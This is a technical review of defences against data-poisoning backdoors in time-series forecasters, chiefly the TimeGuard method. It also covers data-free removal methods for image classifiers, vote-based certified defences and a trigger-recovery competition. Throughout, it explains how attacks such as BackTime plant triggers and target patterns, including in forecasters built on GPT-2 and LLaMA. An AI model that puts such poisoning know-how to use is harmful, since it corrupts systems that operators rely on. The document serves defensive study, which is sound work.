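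They suggest two causes. A forecaster produces continuous output, so it can reduce its error on any window gradually, while a classifier has to switch labels. Because windows overlap, many also contain fragments of altered readings, and these windows are hard to predict whether or not they teach the backdoor. The small size of the alterations may also contribute, because a model that ignores the trigger makes only a modest extra error on a poisoned window. Nobody has measured how much each cause matters.

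### A separate decision for every channel

TimeGuard replaces the decision about a whole window with one decision per channel. For each window t and channel c, a mask m(t, c) is 1 if that part of the window is in the reliable pool and 0 if it isn't. The forecaster then trains on

loss = Σ m(t, c) × error(t, c) / Σ m(t, c)

where error(t, c) is the gap between the forecast for channel c and its recorded future. With about 15,700 training windows and 358 channels, PEMS03 requires some 5.6 million of these decisions.

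Suppose an attacker alters one road sensor's readings at eight in the morning but not the next sensor's. The mask can exclude the first sensor's false future values and keep the second sensor's genuine ones. The model still receives both sensors' histories, including the trigger, when it forecasts the second sensor's values. This may help, because the model gets an example of the trigger followed by ordinary traffic on another road.

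### Choosing the first pool

Two filters select the first pool. One of them runs the series backwards. Nguyen and colleagues train a second model, the backcaster, for ten epochs on the whole poisoned dataset. It has the same architecture as the forecaster, but it receives each window's future in reverse order and has to reconstruct the history, also in reverse order:

reverse loss = error between backcaster(reversed future) and the reversed history

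On each channel, the filter keeps the 20% of windows with the lowest reverse loss. Poisoned windows should have a higher reverse loss because the attacker makes the target predictable from the trigger, but not necessarily the trigger from the target. This reasoning fits BackTime, whose triggers vary, better than the Random attack, whose trigger and target shape are both fixed and therefore predict each other equally reliably.

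The other filter looks for windows that are too much alike. It compares two windows, x and y, on the same channel by a weighted correlation over all 24 steps of history and future:

r(x, y) = Σ ω_τ (x_τ − x̄)(y_τ − ȳ) / √[Σ ω_τ (x_τ − x̄)² × Σ ω_τ (y_τ − ȳ)²]

ω_τ = exp(−(τ − L_in)² / 2σ²), with σ = 2

Here x̄ and ȳ are averages that use the same weights. Correlation ignores the level and scale of the readings, so r compares only shapes. The distance between two windows is 1 − r, which is 0 for identical shapes and about 1 for unrelated ones. Each window's score is its average distance from its K nearest neighbours, where K is 20 or 32. The 20% of windows with the highest scores pass.

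A poisoned window should fail this test because many other windows share its trigger and target. Each attacked PEMS03 channel has about 470 injections, far more than the 20 or 32 neighbours used to compute the score.

The weights ω_τ are greatest where the history meets the future and fall quickly on both sides. When an injection sits exactly at that boundary, the eleven steps that BackTime alters carry about 99% of the total weight. The filter therefore suits BackTime very well, but it may be less suited to other attacks. Liu and colleagues leave a gap between the trigger and the target pattern. With a gap of five steps, the seven steps of the target would carry only about 1% of the weight, and the filter would have to rely almost entirely on the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues cite this attack but don't test TimeGuard against it.

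Only windows that pass both filters enter the first pool. If the filters were independent, the pool would hold 20% × 20% = 4% of the windows on each channel, or about 630 on PEMS03. The actual share may be smaller, because a window with an unusual shape is probably also hard to reconstruct backwards. The forecaster trains on this pool for ten epochs.

### Why poisoned windows should look alike

The neighbour filter rests on a theorem about a simplified forecaster, a Nadaraya–Watson kernel regressor. This model forecasts by averaging the futures of all the training windows. Each one gets a weight of exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between its history and the new history, so similar windows count most. For a history x that contains the trigger, let T(x) be the attacker's target. Nguyen and colleagues prove that

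distance between forecast and T(x) ≤ (N_bg × M × ε) / (N_p × exp(−γσ_p²)) + L_T × σ_p

- N_p is the number of poisoned training windows, and N_bg is the number of other windows.
- M is an upper limit on the distance between T(x) and the future of any of the other windows.
- ε is the weight of the non-poisoned history most similar to x.
- σ_p is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between x and the poisoned histories.
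- L_T limits how quickly the attacker's target changes as the history changes.

The proof treats one channel at a time and assumes that M is finite and that the target changes smoothly, as L_T requires. Applying it to a real forecaster also assumes that a neural network behaves roughly like this weighted average.

Ordinary windows greatly outnumber poisoned ones, so the poisoned futures can dominate the average only if their histories are much more similar to the triggered input than the ordinary histories are. If the poisoned histories are scattered, no input can be close to most of them, and their weights shrink exponentially. An attacker therefore has good reason to make the poisoned windows similar to one another.

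The theorem, however, only sets a maximum on the forecast's distance from the attacker's target. It proves that a tight cluster of poisoned windows can be enough for a backdoor to work, but not that a backdoor needs one, because a forecast can land much closer to the target than the maximum.

The maximum may also be too high to be informative. If 3% of windows are poisoned, N_bg / N_p is about 32, so the first term is smaller than M only if every ordinary history has less than about 1/32 of the weight of a typical poisoned one. BackTime makes small changes to real readings, so some ordinary histories may well resemble a triggered one closely enough to exceed that weight.

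The measurements are better evidence than the theorem. Poisoned windows clustered on the attacked channels of the Weather dataset. BackTime's triggers also have similar shapes in Nguyen and colleagues' plots of PEMS03 forecasts, even though the attack generates a new trigger each time.

### Expanding the pool

A pool of 4% is too small to train a good forecaster, so TimeGuard enlarges it over another 90 epochs. In each epoch, it does the following on every channel:

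1. Set the pool's share of the windows, g, which rises steadily from 20% to 50%.
2. Score each window by its distance from its nearest neighbours outside the current pool.
3. Take as candidates the share π × g with the highest scores, where π is 1.25 or 1.5.
4. Fill the new pool with the candidates that have the lowest forecasting loss.
5. Train the forecaster on the new pool.

As the pool grows, the windows left outside it should contain a higher proportion of poisoned ones, so a window that resembles them is more suspect. The published algorithm measures distance from these untrusted windows, although Nguyen and colleagues' plain-language summary for the conference website describes the step as a check of similarity to trusted examples.

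The factor π sets the balance between shape and loss. When π is 1, every candidate enters the pool and the loss has no effect. When π is 2 and g is 50%, every window is a candidate, so only the loss matters. TimeGuard did worse when π exceeded 1.5, probably because a large π brings the method closer to sorting by loss alone, which fails in forecasting. Nguyen and colleagues instead say that a large π narrows the set of candidates, but by their own definition it widens the set.

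The final pool can't be completely clean on an attacked channel, because it takes 50% of the channel's windows and only about 35% contain no altered readings if injections fall at random times. But the windows that matter most are those with an active backdoor, and they make up only about 19%, so TimeGuard could still leave them all out. In tests with FEDformer under the Random attack, it admitted fewer poisoned windows than a version that sorted by loss alone.

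### Results by dataset and attack

Nguyen and colleagues tested TimeGuard against the Random, BackTime, Manhattan and FreqBack-TSF attacks. Manhattan looks for stretches of real data that resemble the target pattern and uses the readings just before them as the trigger. FreqBack-TSF optimises a single fixed trigger by analysing the frequencies the model responds to. The table gives averages over FEDformer, SimpleTM and TimesNet, and its last column shows the best of the ten other defences that act before, during or after training.

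| Dataset | Attack | Change in clean error | Triggered error without → with TimeGuard | TimeGuard FDER | Best other FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | Random | +1.7% | 17.772 → 104.677 | 0.868 | 0.693 |
| PEMS03 | Manhattan | +0.7% | 20.266 → 97.370 | 0.854 | 0.708 |
| PEMS03 | FreqBack-TSF | +0.3% | 14.683 → 57.759 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| PEMS03 | BackTime | +2.5% | 14.201 → 39.303 | 0.808 | 0.639 |
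| Weather | Random | −5.6% | 14.991 → 177.583 | 0.942 | 0.841 |
| Weather | Manhattan | −4.5% | 38.944 → 101.476 | 0.800 | 0.745 |
| Weather | FreqBack-TSF | +6.8% | 13.449 → 188.781 | 0.919 | 0.799 |
| Weather | BackTime | −0.5% | 15.913 → 66.534 | 0.874 | 0.827 |
| ETTm1 | Random | +8.0% | 1.059 → 6.481 | 0.881 | 0.766 |
| ETTm1 | Manhattan | +9.5% | 1.438 → 6.651 | 0.849 | 0.688 |
| ETTm1 | FreqBack-TSF | +18.3% | 0.752 → 2.053 | 0.736 | 0.664 |
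| ETTm1 | BackTime | +13.8% | 0.805 → 1.443 | 0.652 | 0.648 |

TimeGuard has the highest average in every row, and every competing defence in the last column had clean data. However, the abstract's two main claims hold only for PEMS03, where TimeGuard's triggered error is 1.96 times that of PDB, the best competing defence overall, and TimeGuard's clean error stays within 5% of the undefended model's. On ETTm1 under BackTime, the two defences' triggered errors are almost equal, at 1.443 and 1.422. TimeGuard's clean error on ETTm1 rises by 8% to 18%, which Nguyen and colleagues call a small drop in performance. PDB's clean error rises by about as much, so ETTm1 may be hard for defences in general.

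The triggered errors also need careful interpretation, because they measure only how far the forecasts are from the attacker's target. In a further test on PEMS03, Nguyen and colleagues applied TimeGuard to eight forecasters with different architectures. Under BackTime, the triggered error was between 32 and 41 for all eight. Normal forecasts could plausibly be that far from the target, since those of Lin and colleagues' clean FEDformer were about 40 away.

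Under Random, seven of the eight had triggered errors between 100 and 221. This may be because the random trigger replaces the latest readings with values near the channel's average, so even a sound forecaster starts from the wrong level. The forecast would then be bad even with the backdoor gone. The BackTime results are therefore better evidence of recovery than the higher ratings under Random.

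The BackTime results also show that FDER depends on how well the attack works without a defence. With TimeGuard, TimeMixer and SOFTS have nearly the same triggered errors, at 33.662 and 33.340, but TimeMixer's FDER is only 0.687 while SOFTS's is 0.917. The scores differ because the attack brought the undefended SOFTS model to within 3.185 of the target, but the undefended TimeMixer only to within 21.053.

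#### Language-model forecasters

Three of the larger models in these tests were versions of AutoTimes, which builds a forecaster on a pretrained language model. With GPT-2 as the base, TimeGuard raised BackTime's triggered error from 6.239 to 32.046 and the clean error by 3.8%. With LLaMA-7B, a much larger model, TimeGuard scored 0.899 to PDB's 0.847, and the clean error rose by 1.9%, compared with 8.0% for PDB. Evidence about forecasters built on language models is scarce, partly because attack research has concentrated on other types; *Mind the Intention*, for example, leaves them out.

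#### Attacks on every channel

TimeGuard's design is most useful when many channels are clean, so an attack on all of them is a hard test. When BackTime attacked every PEMS03 channel, TimeGuard scored 0.748 on average and PDB scored 0.690. With SimpleTM as the forecaster, both scored 0.768. TimeGuard raised SimpleTM's triggered error only from 5.817 to 13.938, compared with 36.626 under the usual attack on 30% of channels, so the forecasts probably still leaned heavily towards the attacker's target.

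#### The BadTime attack

Nguyen and colleagues also report an FDER of 0.847 for TimeGuard against BadTime, the long-range attack by Xiang and colleagues, compared with 0.715 for PDB. The published errors don't support that figure. Applying the FDER formula to them gives:

| Forecaster | Triggered error without → with TimeGuard | Published FDER | FDER from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 17.797 → 37.524 | 0.867 | 0.763 |
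| SimpleTM | 18.640 → 37.165 | 0.918 | 0.749 |
| TimesNet | 26.316 → 39.563 | 0.756 | 0.667 |
| Average | 20.918 → 38.084 | 0.847 | 0.727 |

The published ratings are identical to those for FreqBack-TSF on PEMS03, so they are probably a copying mistake. PDB's ratings do match its errors. On the corrected figures, TimeGuard is barely ahead of PDB against BadTime. TimeGuard's clean error is lower (19.332 compared with 21.739), but FDER doesn't count improvements over the undefended model.

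The test is also milder than the attack Xiang and colleagues describe, in which the attacker controls training. Nguyen and colleagues took a fixed trigger from their own reproduction of BadTime, poisoned the data with it and trained the models themselves. The undefended models had an average clean error of 21.698, compared with about 17.6 under the other attacks, so an owner might have noticed that something was wrong.

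#### Other conditions

TimeGuard still worked well under somewhat heavier poisoning. With 4% of time steps and 40% of channels attacked on PEMS03, the triggered error stayed above 35 for all three main forecasters and the clean error rose by less than 5%. The shape of the target affected its performance more. Against BackTime, the average FDER was 0.834 for a rising target but 0.709 for one that goes up and down, and the FDER for TimesNet on the up-and-down target was only 0.571.

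Artificial shifts in the test data lowered the average rating on PEMS03 from 0.807 to 0.751 at worst. On the exchange-rate dataset, where conditions change much more, the average was 0.777, but TimesNet scored 0.518 and its clean error rose by 24%. TimeGuard also worked on hourly counts of bicycle rentals, averaging 0.831 against Random.

The results for longer forecasts are less informative. With 48-step forecasts, BackTime's triggered error was already above 30 without any defence, so TimeGuard had little to repair. TimeGuard's tests of different forecast lengths stop at 48 steps, far short of BadTime's 720.

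### Which parts do the work

To find out which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues removed them in turn. These are the average ratings on PEMS03:

| Version | Random | BackTime |
|---|---|---|
| Full TimeGuard | 0.868 | 0.808 |
| Without the neighbour filter | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Without the reverse filter | 0.865 | 0.796 |
| Without either filter | 0.852 | 0.799 |
| Expanding the pool by loss alone | 0.607 | 0.586 |
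| Judging whole windows | 0.478 | 0.507 |

The defence fails completely if it evaluates whole windows, which strongly supports the idea of signal dilution. Expanding the pool by loss alone is nearly as damaging on average, but the effect depends on the forecaster. Under Random, the rating fell to 0.485 for FEDformer and 0.448 for TimesNet, while SimpleTM still scored 0.889.

Nguyen and colleagues call the two initial filters critical, but removing both lowers the rating by only 0.016 under Random and 0.009 under BackTime. The drop may be small because early mistakes need not last. In its expansion stage, TimeGuard selects a new pool from the whole dataset every epoch and doesn't have to keep any of the first one. The case for the reverse filter is the weakest, because it requires a second model and changes the rating by at most 0.012.

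A similar test under Manhattan is unreliable because the published errors for SimpleTM and FEDformer are identical for three of the reduced versions, which looks like another copying mistake.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried replacing the weighted correlation with a more complex distance measure, based on features from TS2Vec, a neural network that learns to summarise time series. On Weather under BackTime, this lowered the average rating from 0.874 to 0.833, and training TS2Vec took about 22 hours.

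### Where clean data still wins

There are 36 combinations of forecaster, dataset and attack behind the main results, and TimeGuard has the highest rating in 32 of them. The four exceptions all involve FEDformer, and in each one the winner used clean data:

| Dataset and attack | Best defence | TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, BackTime | Fine-tuning, 0.942 | 0.883 |
| Weather, Manhattan | ESTI, 0.892 | 0.843 |
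| ETTm1, BackTime | NAD, 0.694 | 0.582 |
| ETTm1, FreqBack-TSF | Fine-tuning, 0.766 | 0.752 |

On Weather under BackTime, fine-tuning on the clean 5% of windows lowered FEDformer's clean error from 9.609 to 9.517, while TimeGuard raised it to 10.089. On ETTm1 under BackTime, TimeGuard ranked seventh of the eleven defences. It raised the triggered error from 0.911 to 1.304 but also raised the clean error by 16%.

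An operator with a small trusted set and a FEDformer model might therefore do better with fine-tuning, which is also much simpler. With TimesNet, however, TimeGuard beat all ten rivals on every dataset, including PEMS03, where fine-tuning left the backdoor almost intact. An operator could also combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a model after TimeGuard has trained it, or by putting verified windows into the first pool, but Nguyen and colleagues report neither.

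### Clean data in the choice of settings

TimeGuard takes no clean data as input, but its designers may have used some to choose its settings. They tried two values of π and two of K, and they don't say which data or measure they used to choose between them. Their validation data was probably clean, because BackTime alters only the training series. If they compared clean errors on that data, they used clean data that a defender without a trusted set doesn't have, and comparing FDER would also have required the attacker's trigger.

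This probably doesn't account for much of TimeGuard's success. On PEMS03 under BackTime, the average rating stayed between 0.805 and 0.809 as K varied from 10 to 64. It also stayed between about 0.77 and 0.81 as the starting share varied from 10% to 25% and the final share from 40% to 80%. A defender could use the published settings without tuning them and expect similar results on similar data. On very different data, they could not check whether a final pool of 50% was letting in too much poison.

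### The cost of using it

TimeGuard slows training but not the trained model's forecasts. On PEMS03, training took an average of 3,372 seconds with TimeGuard, 1.58 times as long as ordinary training, and 3,073 seconds with PDB. With the LLaMA-7B forecaster, where the model itself takes up most of the time, training with TimeGuard took 1.43 times as long as ordinary training.

The extra training time grows quickly with the size of the dataset. On GBA, a traffic dataset with 2,352 channels and 35,040 time steps, the defence increased training time from 1.8 hours to about 6.2, a factor of 3.53. The neighbour search is probably the main cause. It compares pairs of windows on every channel, and GBA has about 12 times as many such pairs as PEMS03 and about 13 times as much extra training time. Nguyen and colleagues already reduce the search time by finding each window's neighbours once and reusing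 them.

TimeGuard was also less effective on GBA, where its average rating was 0.698, compared with 0.622 for PDB. For SimpleTM, it raised the clean error by 22% and scored 0.566, below PDB's 0.612. TimeGuard would be most demanding to run on a very large sensor network and, on this evidence, less effective there.

Most operators don't know whether anyone has attacked their data, so it also matters how much a defence worsens forecasts when the training data is clean. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on unpoisoned PEMS03 data, TimeGuard raised the average error by 1.8%, from 17.577 to 17.899, while PDB raised it by 8.1%. They report that TimeGuard's performance loss was at most 3.5% for any forecaster, but their own figures for FEDformer show a 6.5% increase in error, from 15.680 to 16.695. TimesNet's error fell by 2.2%. TimeGuard's overall effect on PEMS03 is modest for a precaution, but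 there is no equivalent test on ETTm1, where it did the most harm to clean forecasts.

### Replication and newer defences

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no newer defence against backdoored forecasters than TimeGuard, and no independent group appears to have published a replication of it. All of its results therefore come from its designers, who have released their code, so others can check the figures.

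Other recent work protects forecasters from a different threat, in which an attacker subtly alters the inputs to a sound model. *MorphStrata* (Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) makes many slightly different copies of a "teacher" forecaster so that an attacker can't tailor an input to one known model, but the copies could inherit any backdoor the teacher had learned. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) defends energy forecasts against tampered meter readings. It covers TimeGPT, TimesFM and TimeLLM, which draw on large pretrained models. TimeGuard can't remove a backdoor from a downloaded forecaster of this kind that is already trained, because it works only during training and needs the training data.

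## The case for working without real clean data or sorting

An operator who downloads a trained forecaster may receive only its weights. The operator then has no training set to sort, and may have no clean windows for fine-tuning either. Researchers have tried to remove backdoors from image classifiers using only the weights, or using artificial inputs. An operator who does have the training data can instead train many models on separate parts of it and combine their predictions, without deciding which parts are clean.

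### Pruning the most sensitive filters

In a backdoored classifier, a small trigger greatly changes the output. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) reasoned that some parts of the model must therefore be unusually sensitive, and that they could identify those parts from the weights. They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input.

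Their method, channel-Lipschitz pruning or CLP, scores each filter of a convolutional network. A filter is a group of weights that responds to one pattern in the image. (Zheng and colleagues call filters "channels", but these are unrelated to the channels of a time series.) For filter k in layer l,

Lipschitz constant ≤ σ(filter k) × σ(layer 1) × … × σ(layer l − 1)

where σ, the spectral norm, is the most that a set of weights can stretch any input. All filters in a layer share the factors for the earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare the filters' own norms:

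1. Arrange each filter's weights as a matrix and calculate its spectral norm.
2. Find the mean μ and the standard deviation s of these norms within each layer.
3. Set to zero every filter whose norm exceeds μ + u × s.

CLP has only one setting, u, which was 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP lowered the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81% and accuracy from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered the success rate from 97.47% to 1.89%, while the best of four rival methods, each given 1,000 clean images, lowered it to 17.62%. The CIFAR-10 comparison with rivals is less reliable because the published figures for NAD and another pruning method are identical under three of the seven attacks. CLP took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

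Zheng and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind the score. They measured how much the trigger changed each filter's activation in a model with a BadNets backdoor. Most of the filters with the largest changes had abnormally high norms.

The method is fast, but u is hard to choose. As u falls, the backdoor disappears before accuracy drops, which leaves a safe range of values. For most of the networks tested, that range included values between 3 and 4, but for VGG-16 the best value was about 9, which didn't work on the others. A defender who has only the weights can't find this range, so they have to use a published value without knowing whether it suits the model.

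Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, object that CLP's assumption fails when the trigger changes the input a lot. The Lipschitz constant is based on the ratio of output change to input change, so a large trigger can change the output a lot without any filter being unusually sensitive. Still, CLP reduced the success rate of the Blended attack, which faintly alters the whole image, to 1.90% on CIFAR-10.

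### Copying a model without its backdoor

DHBE, which Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, introduced, trains a replacement model on artificial images. The backdoored model is the teacher T, and the replacement is the student S:

1. Start the student as a copy of the teacher.
2. Train one generator network to produce images x on which the teacher and the student disagree as much as possible.
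3. Train a second generator to produce small patches p that change the student's output as much as possible.
4. Train the student to match the teacher on x and to give the same output with and without p.
5. Repeat thousands of times, with three updates of the student for each update of the generators.

The student's loss is

|T(x) − S(x)| + λ × |S(x) − S(x + p)|, with λ = 0.1

The first term transfers the teacher's behaviour, including the backdoor, and the second penalises any strong reaction to a small patch. When Yan and colleagues ran a version without patches, the attack still succeeded about half the time on average, and up to 98% of the time for some triggers.

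The table gives averages on CIFAR-10 over three attacks, each with three trigger sizes. GDM, which looks for a whole family of possible triggers, also received the attacker's label.

| Method | Clean images | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.95% | 87.31% |
| Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 90.57% | 14.31% |
| Fine-pruning | 2,000 | 91.85% | 30.63% |
| NAD | 2,000 | 90.62% | 3.60% |
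| GDM | 1,000 | 94.19% | 0.27% |
| DHBE | None | 94.27% | 1.59% |

A further test suggests that a backdoor can survive even when the attack success rate is low. Yan and colleagues pasted the same BadNets trigger into each image nine times. On models defended with NAD, the average success rate rose from 3.57% with one copy to 62.24% with nine. On models defended with DHBE, it rose from 0.05% to 1.20%.

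DHBE took about six hours on one graphics card. It depends on triggers being small compared with the differences between classes. By Yan and colleagues' measure, the two closest classes in CIFAR-10, cats and dogs, are about 283 units apart, while a patch of five by five pixels changes an image by at most 75. A model can therefore ignore such patches and still tell cats from dogs. All the triggers in these tests were patches, so the results give little evidence about triggers that cover the whole image.

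### Reconstructing the training data

Model inversion is a way of trying to recover training examples from a model's weights, which retain some information about the training data. Privacy researchers study it as a threat, but a defender could use the recovered examples in place of a clean dataset.

In its simplest form, inversion starts with a random image and adjusts the pixels until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. With colour photographs this produces something close to noise. Newer methods restrict the search to images that a pretrained generator G can produce. They look for an input z to the generator that minimises

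(the model's error on G(z) for the chosen class) − (how realistic G(z) looks to a second network)

Chen and colleagues found that realistic images weren't enough. They reconstructed images of traffic signs with almost perfect visual quality and gave them to I-BAU, the removal method that was very sensitive to contamination in earlier tests. The average attack success rate was still more than ten times as high as with real clean images.

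Chen and colleagues traced the problem to two kinds of instability and added a penalty for each. The first was that tiny changes to the reconstructed images could alter the model's predictions, so I-BAU found those changes and trained the model to resist them instead of the trigger. The second was that the error on the images was sensitive to small changes in the weights, so fine-tuning on the images damaged accuracy. A heavier penalty on the first kind lowered the attack success rate from 27% to 2%, but accuracy stayed between 72% and 82%. Penalising the second kind kept accuracy between 94% and 97%, but left the attack success rate between 37% and 49%.

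Their method, FRED, uses both penalties. It alternates between finding the small change that most disturbs the predictions for a batch of images and adjusting the images to withstand it. Chen and colleagues report that I-BAU works about as well with the resulting images as with the same number of real ones, and sometimes better. Adding one real clean image per class could work better than using 20 clean images without FRED.

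FRED replaces the trusted clean dataset with a trusted generator. Chen and colleagues found no triggers in the reconstructed images when the generator was trained on clean data, and they support this finding with a theoretical analysis. The generator's training data needn't come from the same distribution as the model's, which makes it easier to find, but the defender still has to trust that it is clean.

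### Applying these repairs to a forecaster

CLP, DHBE and FRED were developed for image classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen defences to forecasting, but not these three, each of which would face a different obstacle there.

CLP could run on many forecasters almost unchanged, since it needs neither data nor classes. But a forecasting backdoor may not require much extra sensitivity. If BackTime's four-step trigger and seven-step target pattern are at their limits of 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations throughout, the forecast changes by about 2.6 times as much as the input, measured as the square root of the summed squares. The ratio is about 1.7 for a sound forecaster that raises all 12 forecast steps by 0.2 when the last four readings rise by 0.2. This contrast is much weaker than in a classifier whose answer changes because of a few pixels, though these rough figures describe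 the whole model and individual filters might still stand out.

DHBE has a more basic difficulty with time series, because it trains the student to ignore small disturbances. This does little harm in image classification, since a picture of a cat still shows a cat after 25 of its 1,024 pixels change. But a forecaster should react when the last four readings change, because they may be the first sign of a traffic jam. Training it to ignore every short disturbance could remove the backdoor but also make the forecaster useless.

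To defend a forecaster, FRED would need a generator of realistic traffic or temperature series, trained on clean data. It also uses the model to reconstruct examples of a chosen class, and a forecaster has no classes. The defender could instead search for histories that lead to a chosen forecast, but a reconstructed history has no recorded future to use as the correct answer.

### Letting many models vote

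Deep Partition Aggregation, or DPA (Levine and Feizi, 2020), leaves poisoned examples in the training data but limits how many models they can affect. It assigns each training example to one of k parts by a fixed rule based on the example's contents, such as the sum of its pixel values. It then trains a separate classifier on each part and predicts the class that gets the most votes.

This comes with a proof for each individual prediction. Suppose that n₁ models vote for the winning class and n₂ for the runner-up. Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and so at most one model and one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. The result therefore can't change as long as

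number of examples added or removed ≤ (n₁ − n₂) / 2

rounded down, after subtracting one from the margin if the runner-up would win a tie. With 1,200 models, of which 900 answer "3" and 200 answer "8", the margin is 700 and the prediction survives any 350 additions or removals. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because its new contents may send it to a different part. The same prediction therefore tolerates only 175 altered examples.

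The guarantee also covers inputs that contain a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this assumes the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The defender can also calculate the guarantee from a poisoned dataset, in which case it gives the smallest attack that could have changed the answer.

| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half of the test images |
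|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers nine changes in 50,000 images, or about 0.02%, whereas many of the attacks discussed earlier alter 10%. Accuracy is more than 20 points below that of an ordinary model because each classifier is trained on only 1,000 images. Using more classifiers raises the highest possible margin but leaves each with less data, and on CIFAR-10 the number of changes tolerated falls.

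Levine and Feizi get much better results against attackers who change only labels. All the models can then learn from every image without its label. With 1,000 models, the defence tolerates 392 false labels on CIFAR-10 with 89.02% accuracy. This version can't help a forecasting model, because its labels come from the same series as its inputs.

Later methods improve on the guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and gives each piece to several overlapping models. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) holds a second vote between the two leading classes. This raises the share of images with a guaranteed correct answer by up to 3 or 4 percentage points, and by about 12 to 27 on a boosted version of DPA. The resources required are still a problem for the whole approach. *Certified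 Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that a defender may have to train, store and run thousands of models, and may need thousands of times more data than one classifier requires.

### Voting by blocks of time

The following analysis applies the DPA argument to the usual attack on PEMS03. It is a calculation, and no experiment has tested it.

The defender can't divide individual windows among a forecaster's models, because one injection overlaps 34 windows and could reach 34 models. The defender would have to cut the series into blocks of consecutive time steps and form windows only within each block. An injection would then affect one model, or two if it crosses a boundary between blocks.

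Forecasts are numbers, so the median has to replace the vote. With 51 models, the median is the 26th forecast in order of size. If an attacker controls m of the models, and m is at most 25, the median must lie between the (26 − m)th and the (26 + m)th of the forecasts that the models would have made after clean training. With three models, the attacker could move it no further than the 23rd or the 29th of those forecasts, but with 26 or more the attacker could move it any distance.

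The training part of PEMS03 would give each of the 51 models about 308 time steps, or 26 hours of traffic. At a poisoning rate of 3%, each block contains about nine injections. If injections fall at random times, a block escapes them all with a probability of

0.97³¹⁸ ≈ 1 in 16,000

so the attack almost certainly reaches every model and the guarantee lapses. Shorter blocks don't solve the problem. Even a block of 24 steps, which holds a single window, escapes only 35% of the time, so no block length leaves most of the models untouched. The models might still resist the backdoor in practice, since nine injections are few to learn from. But a single day is also very little data for learning to forecast traffic.

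Dividing the sensors among the models doesn't restore the guarantee either, because every model that forecasts an attacked road has to learn from that road's recorded future values, including the false ones.

Voting by time is more promising against a short attack. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) limit how long the attack lasts, or how long ago it began, but not how many examples it poisons. If each model learns from n consecutive periods, an attack lasting τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 models. They tested this on news headline classification, with one model per month and a vote among the latest 24. For a sizeable share of the headlines that the vote classified correctly, the result was guaranteed to stay correct under attacks lasting up to six to nine months.

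An operator who retrains every month could adopt this with little extra work, because each update needs only one new model and the old ones stay in use. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker can't insert data with a date before the attack began. An intruder who can rewrite a stored archive breaks that assumption for future training, but can't change the models already trained on the original readings. The operator still needs some outside reason to believe that the intrusion was short, but this requires less trust than a clean set does.

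### The Trojan Horse Hunt

From May to August 2025, the European Space Agency ran a Kaggle competition on recovering triggers from forecasting models, and 217 teams took part. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes the task, which imitates a security check on an updated model when the inspector doesn't have access to the new training data.

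Entrants received 45 N-HiTS forecasters trained on three channels of spacecraft telemetry. The organisers had trained one clean model on 14 years of readings, then fine-tuned copies of it on poisoned data. One of the 45 was a control with no backdoor. Each trigger was 75 steps long, and when an attacker added it to the readings, the backdoored model repeated its shape in the forecast. Entrants knew how long the triggers were and how the models responded to them, but not the shapes or the delay.

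The task was to reconstruct all 45 triggers. The score for each was

average over 225 values of min(|true value − guessed value| / range, 1)

where 225 is 75 steps on three channels, and the range is the gap between the trigger's highest and lowest values, with zero included. A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The final ranking used 30 of the triggers, and Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, give the results:

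| Entry | Score | Running time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| AmbrosM (first) | 0.04428 | 13 hours 7 minutes |
| ESA Sports (second) | 0.05131 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Shotte (third) | 0.05708 | Not published |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.15039 | 42 minutes |
| All zeros | 0.17306 | – |

Most of the true values are zero because 28 of the 45 triggers affect only one channel, so an answer of all zeros scores fairly well. Only half of the teams beat that score. The winning reconstructions, however, were close to the real triggers, with small errors mainly at the edges.

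The winner, AmbrosM, first tried 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, and adjusted the best ones by stretching, shifting and smoothing them. Gradient descent then looked for a trigger that had a strong effect and that the forecast copied accurately. A last refinement used the fact that the model repeats its trigger. For a history X, a model f and a trigger T,

f(X + T) − f(X) ≈ T

so AmbrosM repeatedly replaced the candidate with the response it produced. ESA Sports bred and mutated 100 candidates over 50 generations, using gradient descent to improve the best. Both teams tested candidates at several positions in the history and set channels with no clear response to zero.

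Entrants in the competition received trusted data, including the clean training series and the clean model. The two leading teams added their candidate triggers to windows from the clean series, but neither team's published method uses the clean model. Kotowski and colleagues had expected some entrants to compare the clean model's weights with those of the backdoored models, but all seven of the leading methods they could examine searched for triggers. The clean windows may not have been essential either, because the search compares forecasts for the same window with and without the candidate trigger. A few tampered windows might therefore do little harm, although the competition didn't test this.

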